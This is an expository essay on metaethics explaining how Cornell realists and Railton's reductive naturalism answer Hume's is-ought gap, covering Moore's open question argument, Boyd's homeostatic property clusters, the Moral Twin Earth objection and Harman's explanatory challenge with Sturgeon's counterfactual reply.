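# Cornell Realism and Railton's Reductive Naturalism as Answers to Hume's Is-Ought Gap

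## What does Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" show, and what does it leave open?

The is-ought gap is the claim that no set of purely non-moral premises yields a moral conclusion by logic and the meanings of words alone. It goes back to a remark by David Hume in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 3, 1740). Many twentieth-century philosophers took the gap as a reason to reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true, and true independently of what anyone believes or feels about them. In the 1980s four American philosophers, Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon, David Brink and Peter Railton, disputed that inference. They accepted the gap but held that there are moral facts, and that these are natural facts, open to broadly empirical study.

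Boyd, Sturgeon, Brink and Railton defend forms of moral naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties. The first three hold that these properties need no definition in non-moral words. Their version is called Cornell realism because Boyd and Sturgeon taught at Cornell University and Brink took his doctorate there. Railton, a reductive naturalist, goes further and tries to say in non-moral terms what a property such as rightness consists in. Both versions have to explain why, if moral facts are natural facts, nobody can derive them from the rest of what we know about nature.

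### Hume's passage

Hume's remark comes at the end of a long argument that reason does not discover the difference between virtue and vice. He holds that reason can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact, so if it discovered vice, vice would have to be either a relation between things or a matter of fact. He argues that vice is not a relation by describing a sapling that grows until it overtops and destroys its parent oak. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderous child has to its parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty. He argues that vice is not a matter of fact by considering a wilful murder. An observer who examines the murder from every side finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice, until he looks inside himself and finds a feeling of disapproval.

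Hume complains that writers on morality begin by proving the existence of God or commenting on human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every proposition. Since this "ought" expresses some new relation, he argues, they must give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable", that it could be deduced from propositions of an entirely different sort. Hume thought that a little attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

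On the ordinary reading, Hume denies that any "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes this to be a point about deduction in general, because the conclusion of a valid inference contains nothing that is not already in the premises. For example, the inference from "God commands me to do X" to "I ought to do X" is invalid. Adding the premise "If God commands me to do X, then I ought to do X" makes it valid, but that premise is a moral principle. The point predates its use by anti-realists, and philosophers who believed in moral truths accepted it. Pigden credits it to the rationalist Ralph Cudworth, who wrote before Hume, and notes that Thomas Reid readily accepted it after Hume.

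The logician A. N. Prior objected in 1960 that a conclusion containing "ought" can validly follow from a premise without one. His example was that "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." Pigden answers that any other clause of the same grammatical type could replace the "ought" clause and the inference would still be valid. He therefore restates the gap as the claim that premises without an "ought" never entail a conclusion with an "ought" that cannot be replaced in this way.

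Hume himself may not have meant what the passage is ordinarily taken to mean. Sturgeon (2001), in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Naturalism in Hume's Treatise*, points out that the ordinary reading makes the passage contradict the paragraph before it, where Hume writes that a person who calls an action vicious means only that he has a feeling of blame when he contemplates it. If that is what the judgment means, a moral conclusion follows from a fact about the person's feelings. Sturgeon tries to resolve the conflict by making the gap depend on Hume's naturalism. He argues that no "ought" follows from an "is" precisely because moral judgments state the facts they do about our sentiments. If he is right, the text that critics of naturalism favour most was written by a naturalist, though one who located moral facts in our own feelings, as no realist would. The argument that later philosophers drew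 from the passage still needs an answer, whatever Hume meant.

### From the gap to anti-realism

Anti-realism is any view that denies moral realism. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude or a prescription and does not state a fact. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, hold that moral sentences do purport to state facts and that none of them is true. The gap by itself establishes neither view. It needs company:

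1. No derivation by logic and the meanings of words leads from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.
2. If moral facts were natural facts, there would be such a derivation.
3. So moral facts are not natural facts.
4. Only natural facts exist.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The argument is valid, but Hume's remark supplies only step 1, and it does not support non-cognitivism without steps 2 and 4. This helps with a puzzle that Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, takes from the philosopher Frank Snare, who read Hume as a non-cognitivist but could not see how the is-ought passage was supposed to support that view. Brink (1989), in *Moral Realism and the Is/Ought Thesis*, attributes an argument of this form to the non-cognitivists. They held that the gap rules out naturalism and leaves the realist with an absurd belief in non-natural facts, so non-cognitivism is the only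 sane response.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare used non-cognitivism to explain the gap. He held that an "ought" does not follow from an "is" because a moral judgment is akin to an order, and descriptions do not imply orders. Pigden observes in *Naturalism* that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows by logic from premises that leave hedgehogs out, yet nobody infers that sentences about hedgehogs are commands. The same feature of deduction accounts for both gaps, so Hare's explanation is not the only one, though this does not show that non-cognitivism is false.

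That leaves steps 2 and 4. Step 4 depends on what counts as a natural fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), natural facts are usually understood as the kind we learn about through scientific methods, but philosophers agree on little beyond that. A realist who thinks there are also non-natural facts can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4, as G. E. Moore did. The naturalists of the 1980s did not dispute step 4. They rejected step 2, the claim that if moral facts were natural, an "ought" could be derived from an "is".

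### Moore's open question

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) gives the classic reason for believing step 2. It considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If we desire to desire A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and that question is as intelligible as whether A itself is good. This plainly differs from asking whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire. Similarly, someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant.

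Moore argued that for every natural property N, the question whether a thing with N is good stays open. The question whether an unmarried man is a bachelor, by contrast, is closed, because anyone who has to ask does not understand the words. If "good" meant the same as "N", asking whether a thing with N is good would show the same confusion, and it never does. So "good" is not synonymous with any such term, and Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from every natural one. The argument works equally well for "right" and "ought".

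Moore argued against the claim that goodness is identical to any natural property. He allowed that goodness and some natural property might always go together. For example, what we desire to desire may in fact always be good.

Philosophers have attacked Moore's argument even as an argument about meaning. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it begs the question, since a person who accepts the definition will regard the question as closed. Michael Smith pointed out that an analysis can be correct without being obvious, since otherwise no philosophical analysis could be informative. These objections matter to analytic naturalists, who reject step 1 because they think moral words have non-moral synonyms. The Cornell realists and Railton do not need the objections, because they can accept Moore's conclusion about words.

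### Brink's diagnosis and the case of water

Naturalists must reject Moore's move from words to properties. Brink (2001), in *Realism, Naturalism, and Moral Semantics*, describes Moore as trying to establish a metaphysical thesis by semantic means. Moore's hidden premise, which Brink calls the semantic test for properties, is that two terms pick out the same property only if they mean the same. Without it, the open question shows that "good" and "N" differ in meaning, but not whether goodness and N-ness differ.

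The distinction between analytic truths and synthetic identities matters here. An analytic truth, such as "bachelors are unmarried", is true by the meanings of its words. A synthetic identity is a true statement that two terms with different meanings name the same thing or property. The standard example is "water is H2O". People used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists discovered what water was, and the chemists did not discover it by reflecting on the word.

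Now take a glass of water and the following inference:

- The glass holds H2O.
- So the glass holds water.

The inference from "the glass contains H2O" to "the glass contains water" is not logically valid, because "water" appears nowhere in the premise. The meanings of the words do not justify it either, since a person could understand both sentences and accept only the first. Yet both sentences describe the same fact about the glass. The inference becomes valid with the added premise "water is H2O", which was a discovery.

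A moral case can run the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rightness is the property of producing more happiness than any alternative:

- This policy produces more happiness than any alternative.
- To be right is to produce more happiness than any alternative.
- So this policy is right.

The inference fails without the middle line, as Hume would predict. It succeeds when the line is included, but that line contains the word "right", so the moral conclusion has not come from purely non-moral premises. Pigden makes the same point in his 1989 paper, where he argues that a synthetic identity between a moral property and a natural one may count as a moral premise, so using it does not close the gap. But if the identity is true, the first and last lines report the same fact, and the need for a premise linking them is not evidence that moral and natural facts are distinct.

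A critic might reply that different sentences state different facts, so the fact that the policy is right differs from the fact that it produces the most happiness. We can count facts that way, but then the fact that the glass holds water also differs from the fact that it holds H2O, and nobody concludes from this that water is non-natural or doesn't exist.

The naturalist must claim that the two properties are identical, not merely that they occur together. Every creature with a heart may also have kidneys, but having a heart is a different property from having kidneys. Moore could accept that rightness and the production of happiness are related in that way. The water example shows that an identity is possible, and so that step 2 is false as a general principle about properties and the words for them. The naturalist must still argue for any particular identity.

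The comparison also suits Railton better than Sturgeon. "H2O" is a second name for water, and a reductive naturalist like Railton looks for a second, non-moral name for rightness. A Cornell realist like Sturgeon need not expect to find one. If asked which natural property goodness is, he can answer that it is goodness, and that other sciences may have no term for it. Step 2 then also fails because moral facts could be natural even if no non-moral expression named them, which would leave no identity statement to use as a bridge.

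### What the naturalists concede

Pigden's distinction between three kinds of autonomy lets us state the concession exactly. Ethics is logically autonomous if no moral conclusion follows logically from non-moral premises. It is semantically autonomous if moral words have no non-moral synonyms or paraphrases. It is ontologically autonomous if moral judgments are true only when they correspond to moral facts and properties of a wholly separate kind.

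The Cornell realists and Railton accept logical and semantic autonomy but deny ontological autonomy. They can do so consistently because the three don't have to go together. Logical autonomy can hold without semantic autonomy. "Hedgehog" and "*Erinaceus europaeus*" are synonyms, but no conclusion about hedgehogs follows by logic alone from a premise that mentions only *Erinaceus europaeus*, because the definition has to be added as a further premise. "Water" and "H2O" show that semantic autonomy can hold without ontological autonomy, since they are not synonyms but name the same stuff.

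Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning includes what it refers to, and on that view "water is H2O" might count as true by meaning. Brink notes this possibility but still does not call his naturalism analytic, because he thinks analytic truths should be fairly obvious and competent speakers should have authority about them. The concession is therefore that a speaker cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" just by understanding the words.

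Natural facts may still determine moral facts despite Hume's gap. If water is H2O, a glass cannot hold H2O without holding water. Likewise, if rightness is some natural property N, an action cannot have N without being right. The natural facts would then necessitate the moral ones, though nobody could see this from meanings alone. A moral conclusion does not follow from the natural facts by logic and meaning, but it may follow in the sense that the facts could not obtain unless it were true.

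Much of the appeal of Moore's semantic test came from a failure to separate these two senses. Brink traces the test to the doctrine that all necessity is analytic, meaning that every necessary truth is true by virtue of meaning. A property is necessarily identical with itself, so under this doctrine any identity between goodness and N-ness would have to show up in the meanings of the words. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave philosophers strong reasons to abandon the doctrine, using water as one of their examples. Brink adds that the doctrine may also be awkward for non-naturalists like Moore, who commonly say that two actions cannot differ morally unless they differ in some natural respect. That is a claim of necessity, so if all necessity were analytic, it would require the links of meaning that the open question argument rules out.

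*Grounding the autonomy of Ethics*, a recent paper, also places the important thesis in metaphysics rather than logic. The thesis concerns whether other facts fully ground the ethical ones, that is, make them obtain. This is much closer to what naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about, and Hume's observation about deduction does not settle it for either side.

Some readers of Moore think the question stays open because no natural property has the tie to motivation or to reasons for action that goodness must have, a worry Brink deliberately sets aside. The criticism of the semantic test does not answer this worry, which has outlived the original argument. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual (2026)* grants that realism about normative properties takes little to establish and presses a "New Open Question" about action instead. The criticism also does not explain how "good" came to name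 one natural property rather than another when no definition picks the property out.

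## What makes "good" name a natural property if no definition does?

"Water" came to name H2O without a definition, because H2O was what people were dealing with when they used the word. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) thinks "good" came to name a natural property in much the same way. To explain how, he borrows from the philosophy of science an account of kinds that have no simple essence and a rule for when a word refers to such a kind.

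### Kinds without a formula

A molecular formula gives a necessary and sufficient condition for being water. Boyd argues that many of the kinds studied in biology, medicine and the social sciences have no such formula. They are homeostatic property clusters, a name he takes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. He lists eleven conditions, which come roughly to this:

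1. The properties in some family occur together in many cases, though logic does not require it.
2. This is no statistical accident. Some of the properties tend to bring about the others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both.
3. The clustering has important effects.
4. The word for the kind has no analytic definition. The cluster and its mechanisms define the kind, and investigators have to find out which properties and mechanisms belong.
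5. Some things have only part of the cluster. Theory can settle some of these cases, but others have no answer even given all the facts.
6. Anyone who sharpened the word to remove the vagueness would make it worse for explanation and prediction.

Boyd's example is health. A healthy person typically digests food, fights off infections and recovers from exertion, and each of these helps to keep the others going. Medical research sometimes overturns common opinion about who is healthier than whom, which it could not do if our concept of health already contained the answer. Yet many comparisons remain open. Boyd imagines researchers who need a sharp ranking of patients' health for a statistical study. Where medical theory didn't settle the order, they would choose one that didn't favour any particular result, because nothing about health itself would settle it either.

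Biological species fit the conditions too. The members of a species have similar but not identical anatomy and behaviour, and some biologists hold that interbreeding keeps their shared traits clustered together. New species arise through intermediate populations, so a scheme that assigned every animal to exactly one species would hide how evolution works.

### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd proposes that moral goodness is such a kind. The properties in the cluster are human goods, the things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are medical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. The goods support one another when enjoyed in moderation. Social mechanisms also hold them together, and Boyd's candidates are mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian relations, rules of courtesy and access to education.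 An action, policy or character trait is morally good to the extent that it fosters the goods or sustains the mechanisms.

He compares moral practice to designing cars. Economy, performance and comfort can conflict, but a good designer balances them, and better engineering allows more of all three.

Boyd calls this view homeostatic consequentialism and offers it as a worked example, without defending it against rival moral theories. He expects that realists could build a similar defence on several of those rivals. If the view is correct, some moral questions have no answer, just as some questions about species have none. Whether goodness exists also becomes partly a question for psychology and social theory, since there is no such kind without the clustering.

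The second condition is the most open to doubt. Health, friendship and independence plausibly support one another within a single life, but less plausibly across a whole society. Boyd remarks that people could explore their need for art only in cultures where some classes had the leisure to produce and enjoy it. That leisure often depended on the labour of people who had none. If some people's goods have regularly depended on other people's deprivation, the cluster of goods found in history is not obviously the one we morally ought to promote. Boyd would look to egalitarian institutions to make everyone's goods support one another, but he concedes that his account rests on optimistic claims about human potential.

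### The reference rule

Even if the cluster exists, something has to make "good" the name for it. According to Boyd, a term refers to a kind when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. The kind's properties then causally regulate how people use the term. The mechanisms include ways of recognising clear instances, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts.

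Boyd argues that human needs regulate "good" in this way. Evolution and ordinary psychology equip people to recognise many of their own and others' needs, and people change their views about what is good as they learn more about those needs. He adds that we identify the moral words of a foreign language by looking for the ones its speakers use to discuss human benefit and harm.

Under this rule, what a word refers to depends on where its usage tends, whereas in Saul Kripke's causal theory it depends on the moment when speakers first attached the word to something. Brink credits John Bennett with noticing that if "right" worked as Kripke describes, we would settle what it refers to by historical research into its first users, and moral argument would be beside the point. Brogaard and Slote (2022) criticize Cornell realism in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* but think Boyd escapes this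 objection. On his view, our needs guide our use of moral words, mostly without our noticing, and what those needs are is itself a substantial ethical question.

Boyd's rule also lets people refer to goodness while being seriously wrong about it. If Boyd is right, the many people who have believed that God's will defines goodness were wrong but could still talk about goodness, just as Newton's followers could talk about mass despite being wrong about space and time. The divine right of kings is a harder case, because the doctrine served the interests of kings and aristocrats. Boyd replies that it would have been useless to kings if talk of rights had not been connected, often enough, with the real needs of everyone else.

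Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objects that the rule picks out the wrong things. Suppose explorers find reptiles that look exactly like tigers. Geirsson argues that since we apply "tiger" by looks, Boyd must count the reptiles as tigers. But Geirsson neglects the words "over time" in the rule. Zoologists would examine the animals, other people would defer to the zoologists, and much of what we say about tigers, such as that they suckle their young, would be true only of the mammals. It is less clear that usage of "good" ever settles on a single kind, because what people say with the word might be about equally true of several overlapping clusters.

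### Which natural property is goodness?

Boyd describes the cluster and leaves research to complete the description. Brink answers that goodness is a functional property, meaning one that a thing has because of the role it plays. For him the role is contributing to human survival and flourishing, and physically very different things can play it. Sturgeon says only that the property is goodness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is fair to demand a non-moral description only from someone who claims that a non-moral term for goodness exists. Jonathan Dancy calls Sturgeon's kind of view "one-term naturalism".

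When the Cornell realists call themselves non-reductive, they mean that moral terms may have no definition in non-moral vocabulary, not that moral facts are something beyond natural facts. Sturgeon accepts that moral facts are "nothing but natural facts" and denies only that it follows that we can define moral expressions in a separate, non-moral vocabulary. Boyd likewise thinks that goodness is probably a physical property, though it may have no definition in the vocabulary of physics. Similarly, a recession involves nothing beyond people, goods and what happens to them, but no physicist could define one in the vocabulary of physics.

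The label suits Sturgeon better than Boyd, because Boyd says, in largely non-moral words, what goodness consists in. His description differs from a reductive definition mainly because it is provisional and gives no exact conditions. That puts him closer to Railton than the usual classification suggests.

A description like Boyd's also faces an objection that Derek Parfit raised in 2011. Parfit argued that if naturalism is true, a moral claim and a natural claim can contain the same information. A statement that they are equivalent would then be trivial, yet statements linking moral and natural facts are plainly substantive. David Copp replies that a statement identifying a moral property with a natural one can be informative, as "water is H2O" is. His reply seems sufficient, since Parfit's reasoning would otherwise make "water is H2O" trivial too. The objection is even less of a problem for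 Sturgeon, because he offers no such identity.

### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd's reference rule comes from the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who published it in 1991 and developed it in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996). It adapts a 1975 thought experiment in which Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers judge that our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ, and a causal theory of reference explains why. If a visitor from Earth says of a glass of XYZ "That isn't water", and a local says "Yes, it is", both speak truly and they have no real dispute.

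On Moral Twin Earth people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They apply the words to actions and institutions, use them in reasoning about well-being, usually act on their verdicts, and give them great weight. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. Suppose the property is consequentialist on Earth (producing the most happiness) and deontological on Moral Twin Earth (following a principle one could will everyone to follow).

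Brogaard and Slote supply a case. A dictator is about to shoot ten people unless you shoot one of them. You choose one at random and shoot, which saves nine lives. Grant that this produces the most happiness but breaks the deontological principle. If causal regulation fixes reference, then:

1. "Right" on Earth refers to producing the most happiness.
2. "Right" on Moral Twin Earth refers to following a principle that one could will everyone to follow.
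3. An Earthling who says "The shooting was right" speaks truly.
4. A Twin Earthling who says "The shooting was not right" also speaks truly.
5. So they contradict each other no more than two people who say "He's at the bank" and "He's not at the bank", one meaning a river bank and the other a financial institution.

But speakers on the two planets do seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" means the same on both planets, so causal regulation cannot fix its reference. They call Boyd's view chauvinistic because it builds one group's moral standards into the meanings of its words. This makes the view a kind of relativism, although realists like Boyd want moral truth to be independent of local opinion.

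The problem also arises on Earth. Horgan and Timmons cite Putnam's dispute with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both men had thought about the matter very carefully, and a little more reflection probably would not have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's rule implies that they meant different things by those words and were not really disagreeing.

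### Could both communities be talking about one property?

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen says he thinks the objection misreads Boyd. He points out that under Boyd's rule, a word refers to goodness only if its users can learn more about goodness over time. It is not enough that their present verdicts match some property. We therefore have to ask what would happen to the two communities if they kept reasoning without bias or bad luck.

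If the two communities' uses of "good" would converge, the same property very probably regulates both, so the communities hold rival theories of the same thing and really disagree. If their uses would never converge, at least one community is failing to learn about goodness. Väyrynen argues that this must be because the word plays a different role in that community, the community began with too many false beliefs, or its methods of moral reasoning are unreliable. He says that once we add any of these explanations, it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same property, and the objection depends on that being clear.

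This shows that the original story leaves out something that matters to Boyd, but it also makes a lot depend on convergence. Väyrynen accepts that, on Boyd's theory, communities that would never converge may refer to different properties. To say that Putnam and Nozick disagreed, the realist must then either bet that their views would have converged in the long run or find a fault in how one of them reasoned.

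Brink instead changes the rule, suggesting that people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever properties play an important role when people justify actions, characters and institutions to one another. A hedonist and a Kantian share that intention, so they can have different conceptions of the same subject. The property that regulates a speaker's use of "right" is the one that would guide that use if the speaker's beliefs were in "dialectical equilibrium", meaning the speaker had adjusted principles and particular judgments until they fitted together.

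Brogaard and Slote argue that this turns Brink into an anti-realist. If equilibrium determines what "right" refers to, they reason, then an action is right if and only if a speaker in equilibrium would believe it right, so moral truth depends on what someone would believe under ideal conditions. The argument confuses the question of which property a word names with the question of which things have that property. What speakers would say on reflection may settle the first without settling the second. Our dispositions help to make "water" a word for H2O, but they don't determine whether a glass contains any. A speaker in equilibrium might also be wrong about the non-moral facts and so falsely believe that an action has the relevant property, in which case the equivalence would fail.

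A different difficulty for Brink is that he needs convergence as much as Boyd does. If hedonists and Kantians would reach different equilibria, different properties regulate their moral terms, even if they share an intention.

In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appealed to the idea that some properties mark deeper divisions in reality than others, and that words tend to refer to them even when a rival property fits people's usage slightly better. If one moral property is privileged in this way, the moral words of Earth and Twin Earth could both refer to it even though people use them differently. The realist then has to explain what privileges that property over its competitors. Boyd might say that his cluster of properties does more to explain human life than any deontological property, and that it exists on both planets because people there have the same needs. But then the Twin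 Earthlings could reflect as well as possible by their own standards and still be wrong about rightness forever. Many realists would accept that, though it fits badly with Boyd's requirement that users of a word be able to learn about what it names.

Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, attributes the problem to modelling "good" on "water" and recommends "healthy" as the model instead. What is healthy for a cat may not be healthy for a human being, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about health. Bloomfield says the same about morals: both communities may be right if we differ from the Twin Earthlings in some relevant way, but otherwise at least one is mistaken. He recognises that this conflicts with the Cornell realists' practice of identifying goodness with one property in every possible world. Boyd, who uses health as an example and defines goodness by human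 needs, could perhaps accept the change. But Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that the Twin Earthlings have the same nature as ours. Bloomfield must then say that at least one community is mistaken, and he still has to explain how both came to be talking about the same thing.

### Disagreement without a shared property

A realist can also grant that the two words refer to different properties but deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. Geirsson reports intuiting both that the words differ in reference and that the speakers disagree. He complains that Horgan and Timmons assume, without argument, that these cannot both be true.

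Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and doesn't require them to mean the same thing by their words or to contradict each other. A couple can disagree about where to live when one says "Let's move" and the other says "Let's stay", though neither has said anything false. Elliott and Isserow are defending analytic naturalism, but a synthetic naturalist can use the same point. They also describe a community that calls actions "right" only when they involve vigorous exercise. We would be much more ready to think these people were just talking about something else. This suggests that much of our sense that the two communities disagree comes from the similar role moral words play in each.

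The reply preserves the disagreement but creates serious problems for a realist. Non-cognitivists have long explained moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes. And if the Earthling and the Twin Earthling both speak truly, the realist cannot say that either is mistaken about the shooting. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* raises the further worry that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know every truth about what is right and about what is "right" in the local sense, and would still have to decide which to act on.

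### How much the intuition is worth

The last option is to keep Boyd's rule and accept that the two communities do not disagree, however strong the intuition that they do. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics advise realists to do this.

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, gives a reason to discount intuitions about the moral case. In Putnam's case, English speakers use their own word "water" and judge whether something is water. In the moral case, they judge whether a word in a language they do not speak means the same as one of theirs. Being able to use a word does not make a person able to judge this. Children pick up moral vocabulary early, and the average child learns about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many of them from a single encounter. It is hard to believe that in learning "right" a child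 also learns which words of an imaginary language would translate it. For Dowell, sameness of meaning is a theoretical notion, and untrained opinion about it has no more authority than untrained opinion about biological processes. Wisdom (2021) argues that our intuitions about both thought experiments are too unstable to support a conclusion either way.

Dowell's argument weakens the objection considerably, because Horgan and Timmons rely on the intuition as evidence about meaning. It does not resolve the practical conflict over whether to shoot, which does not depend on any view about translation. It also removes some of the support for realism, because the causal theory is appealing partly due to intuitions about Putnam's Twin Earth, and those intuitions carry no weight either on Ruth Millikan's account of meaning, which Dowell recommends. Boyd would then have to defend his rule by its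 success in explaining how people use moral words to learn about the world, which assumes that they do learn something.

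## How can moral facts be known if they cannot be derived from non-moral facts?

Boyd assumes in his account of reference that people have been learning about goodness. Hume's gap does not rule this out, because people learn many things they cannot deduce from what they observe. Lecture notes from Harvard (2022) distinguish two kinds of evidence. A fact is deductive evidence for a second fact if it entails the second, and abductive evidence if the second is part of the best explanation of the first. Wet streets do not entail that it rained, but rain may be the best explanation of them. Hume's gap means that non-moral facts give no deductive evidence for moral conclusions. Gilbert Harman argued that they give no abductive evidence either.

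### Harman's challenge

Harman made the argument in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He accepts that people make moral observations. If you turn a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you see at once that they are doing wrong. You need moral concepts to see this, but you also need the concepts of a cat, a child and burning to see the rest. All observation depends on theory in this way, so Harman looks elsewhere for the difference between ethics and science.

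He finds it in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave such trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." We can reasonably explain this thought partly by a proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well on their own, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. Harman thinks the same is true of your judgement about the cat. You think the act is wrong because you see the children burning the cat and your moral outlook condemns cruelty. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference. Even if the children burned the cat "because it is wrong", Harman says, what moved them was their belief that it was wrong.

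MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) breaks the argument into steps:

1. Moral claims never explain the truth of factual claims.
2. A factual claim is evidence for a moral claim only if the moral claim explains it.
3. Inference from factual evidence is the only way to find out that a moral claim is true.
4. So nobody can find out that a moral claim is true.

Harman thought that a principle like step 2 was too strong. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe of any particular American, yet we have evidence for facts about the average because we can work them out from facts about individuals. A reductive naturalist like Railton can give a similar reply for moral facts. The Cornell realists, who do not promise such a way of translating moral claims, reject step 1.

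### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) with a test of whether an assumption is relevant to explaining a fact. The assumption is irrelevant only if the fact would still have obtained, and we could have explained it just as well, had the assumption been false. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics*, Sturgeon supposes that moral facts exist to see what they could explain, and does not use the test to prove that they exist.

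Take our belief that Hitler was morally depraved. The test asks whether we would have believed it if he had not been:

1. Suppose that Hitler had not been depraved.
2. People cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way, so his character would have been different. He would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that he actually had.
3. Without those traits he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews.
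4. If he had not done such things, we would probably not have thought him depraved.

So the belief depends on the fact. Sturgeon assumes that in any world much like ours, only a depraved person would have done what Hitler did. Without that assumption, we could imagine a Hitler who was not depraved but gave the same orders. Sturgeon admits that the assumption is a moral one, though not very controversial.

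Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) describes two other cases to which Sturgeon applies the test. In the first, Midshipman Woodworth had the job of leading a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada mountains, and Sturgeon explains his conduct by the fact that he was "no damned good". The second case is opposition to slavery. Slavery is ancient, but vigorous and widespread opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. If it had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly.

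Moral facts do not explain every moral belief. A man who hates children, and assumes that any child having fun is misbehaving, might see children burning a cat and condemn them. He would have condemned them whatever they were doing to the cat, so the wrongness of burning it would not explain his verdict. Whether moral facts explain a person's moral beliefs is therefore an empirical question about that person.

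Harman may have had a different test in mind, in which we hold every non-moral fact fixed, including Hitler's psychology and his orders, and suppose only that he was not depraved. Sturgeon concedes that we might still have believed Hitler was depraved, but he says the same of the proton. If we hold the trail and the physicist's training fixed, and suppose that physical theory is so badly wrong that such trails do not indicate protons, the physicist would still have thought "proton". Moral and physical facts both pass the first version of the test and both fail the second, so neither version reveals a special problem for ethics.

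The two failures are not quite alike, however. The physicist can run further tests to find out whether something else left the trail. A closer look at the children might show that the cat was already dead, but it could not show that their act was cruel yet not wrong. A naturalist will answer that there is no such discovery to make. If wrongness consists in natural facts, it cannot be absent when those facts are present, just as water cannot be absent from a glass that contains H2O.

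Harman also objected in 1986 that passing the counterfactual test shows that a belief depends on a moral fact, but not why it does. If a car's engine were not humming, the car would not be moving, yet the hum doesn't move the car. Moral facts might accompany the real causes in the same way. Sturgeon replied that moral facts get their causal powers from the natural facts that underlie them, as pain gets its powers from states of the nervous system. This answers Harman only if moral facts are related to natural facts as pain is to the nervous system, rather than as the hum is to the engine, and the counterfactual test alone cannot establish that.

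### Boyd on moral method

Sturgeon uses one moral belief to support another, and he thinks this is no worse than physicists relying on physics they already accept when they treat a vapour trail as evidence of a proton. As Oliveira and Perrine report in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, Sturgeon points out that claims about unobservable things never follow from premises only about observable ones. Similarly, nobody can deduce what a person feels from premises about behaviour alone. Logical behaviourists tried to close that gap by defining mental states in terms of behaviour. When the definitions failed, few philosophers concluded that there were no mental states.

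Boyd turns this comparison into an account of moral method. Scientists rely on accepted theories to decide what an instrument measures, how to design an experiment and which new hypotheses deserve a test. These methods are reliable only because the theories behind them are roughly true. Better theories then lead to better methods, which lead to better theories. Boyd argues that moral reasoning works the same way. Like Brink, he thinks it proceeds by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Boyd points out that scientists also use this method and make discoveries by it, in reply to the many philosophers who thought it could only make our existing opinions more consistent.

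Two of Harman's examples illustrate the adjustment. Suppose you hold that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or one who is much worse off should save the five, which supports the principle. But suppose a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man in Room 306 for his organs. The principle implies that the doctor should do it, but almost everyone judges it wrong. You can revise the principle or distrust the judgment, and your other beliefs will affect which you choose.

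So far this only makes beliefs consistent, and Boyd also needs a way to check them against the world. He argues that observation plays the same role in moral reasoning as it does in science. If goodness is a matter of human needs and what sustains their satisfaction, we can observe it much as we observe other facts about people, partly by introspection and sympathy. Historical events can also serve as unplanned experiments. Boyd thinks that people could not have understood what democracy contributes to human good before the first limited democracies existed, and that only then could they see how peculiar slavery was.

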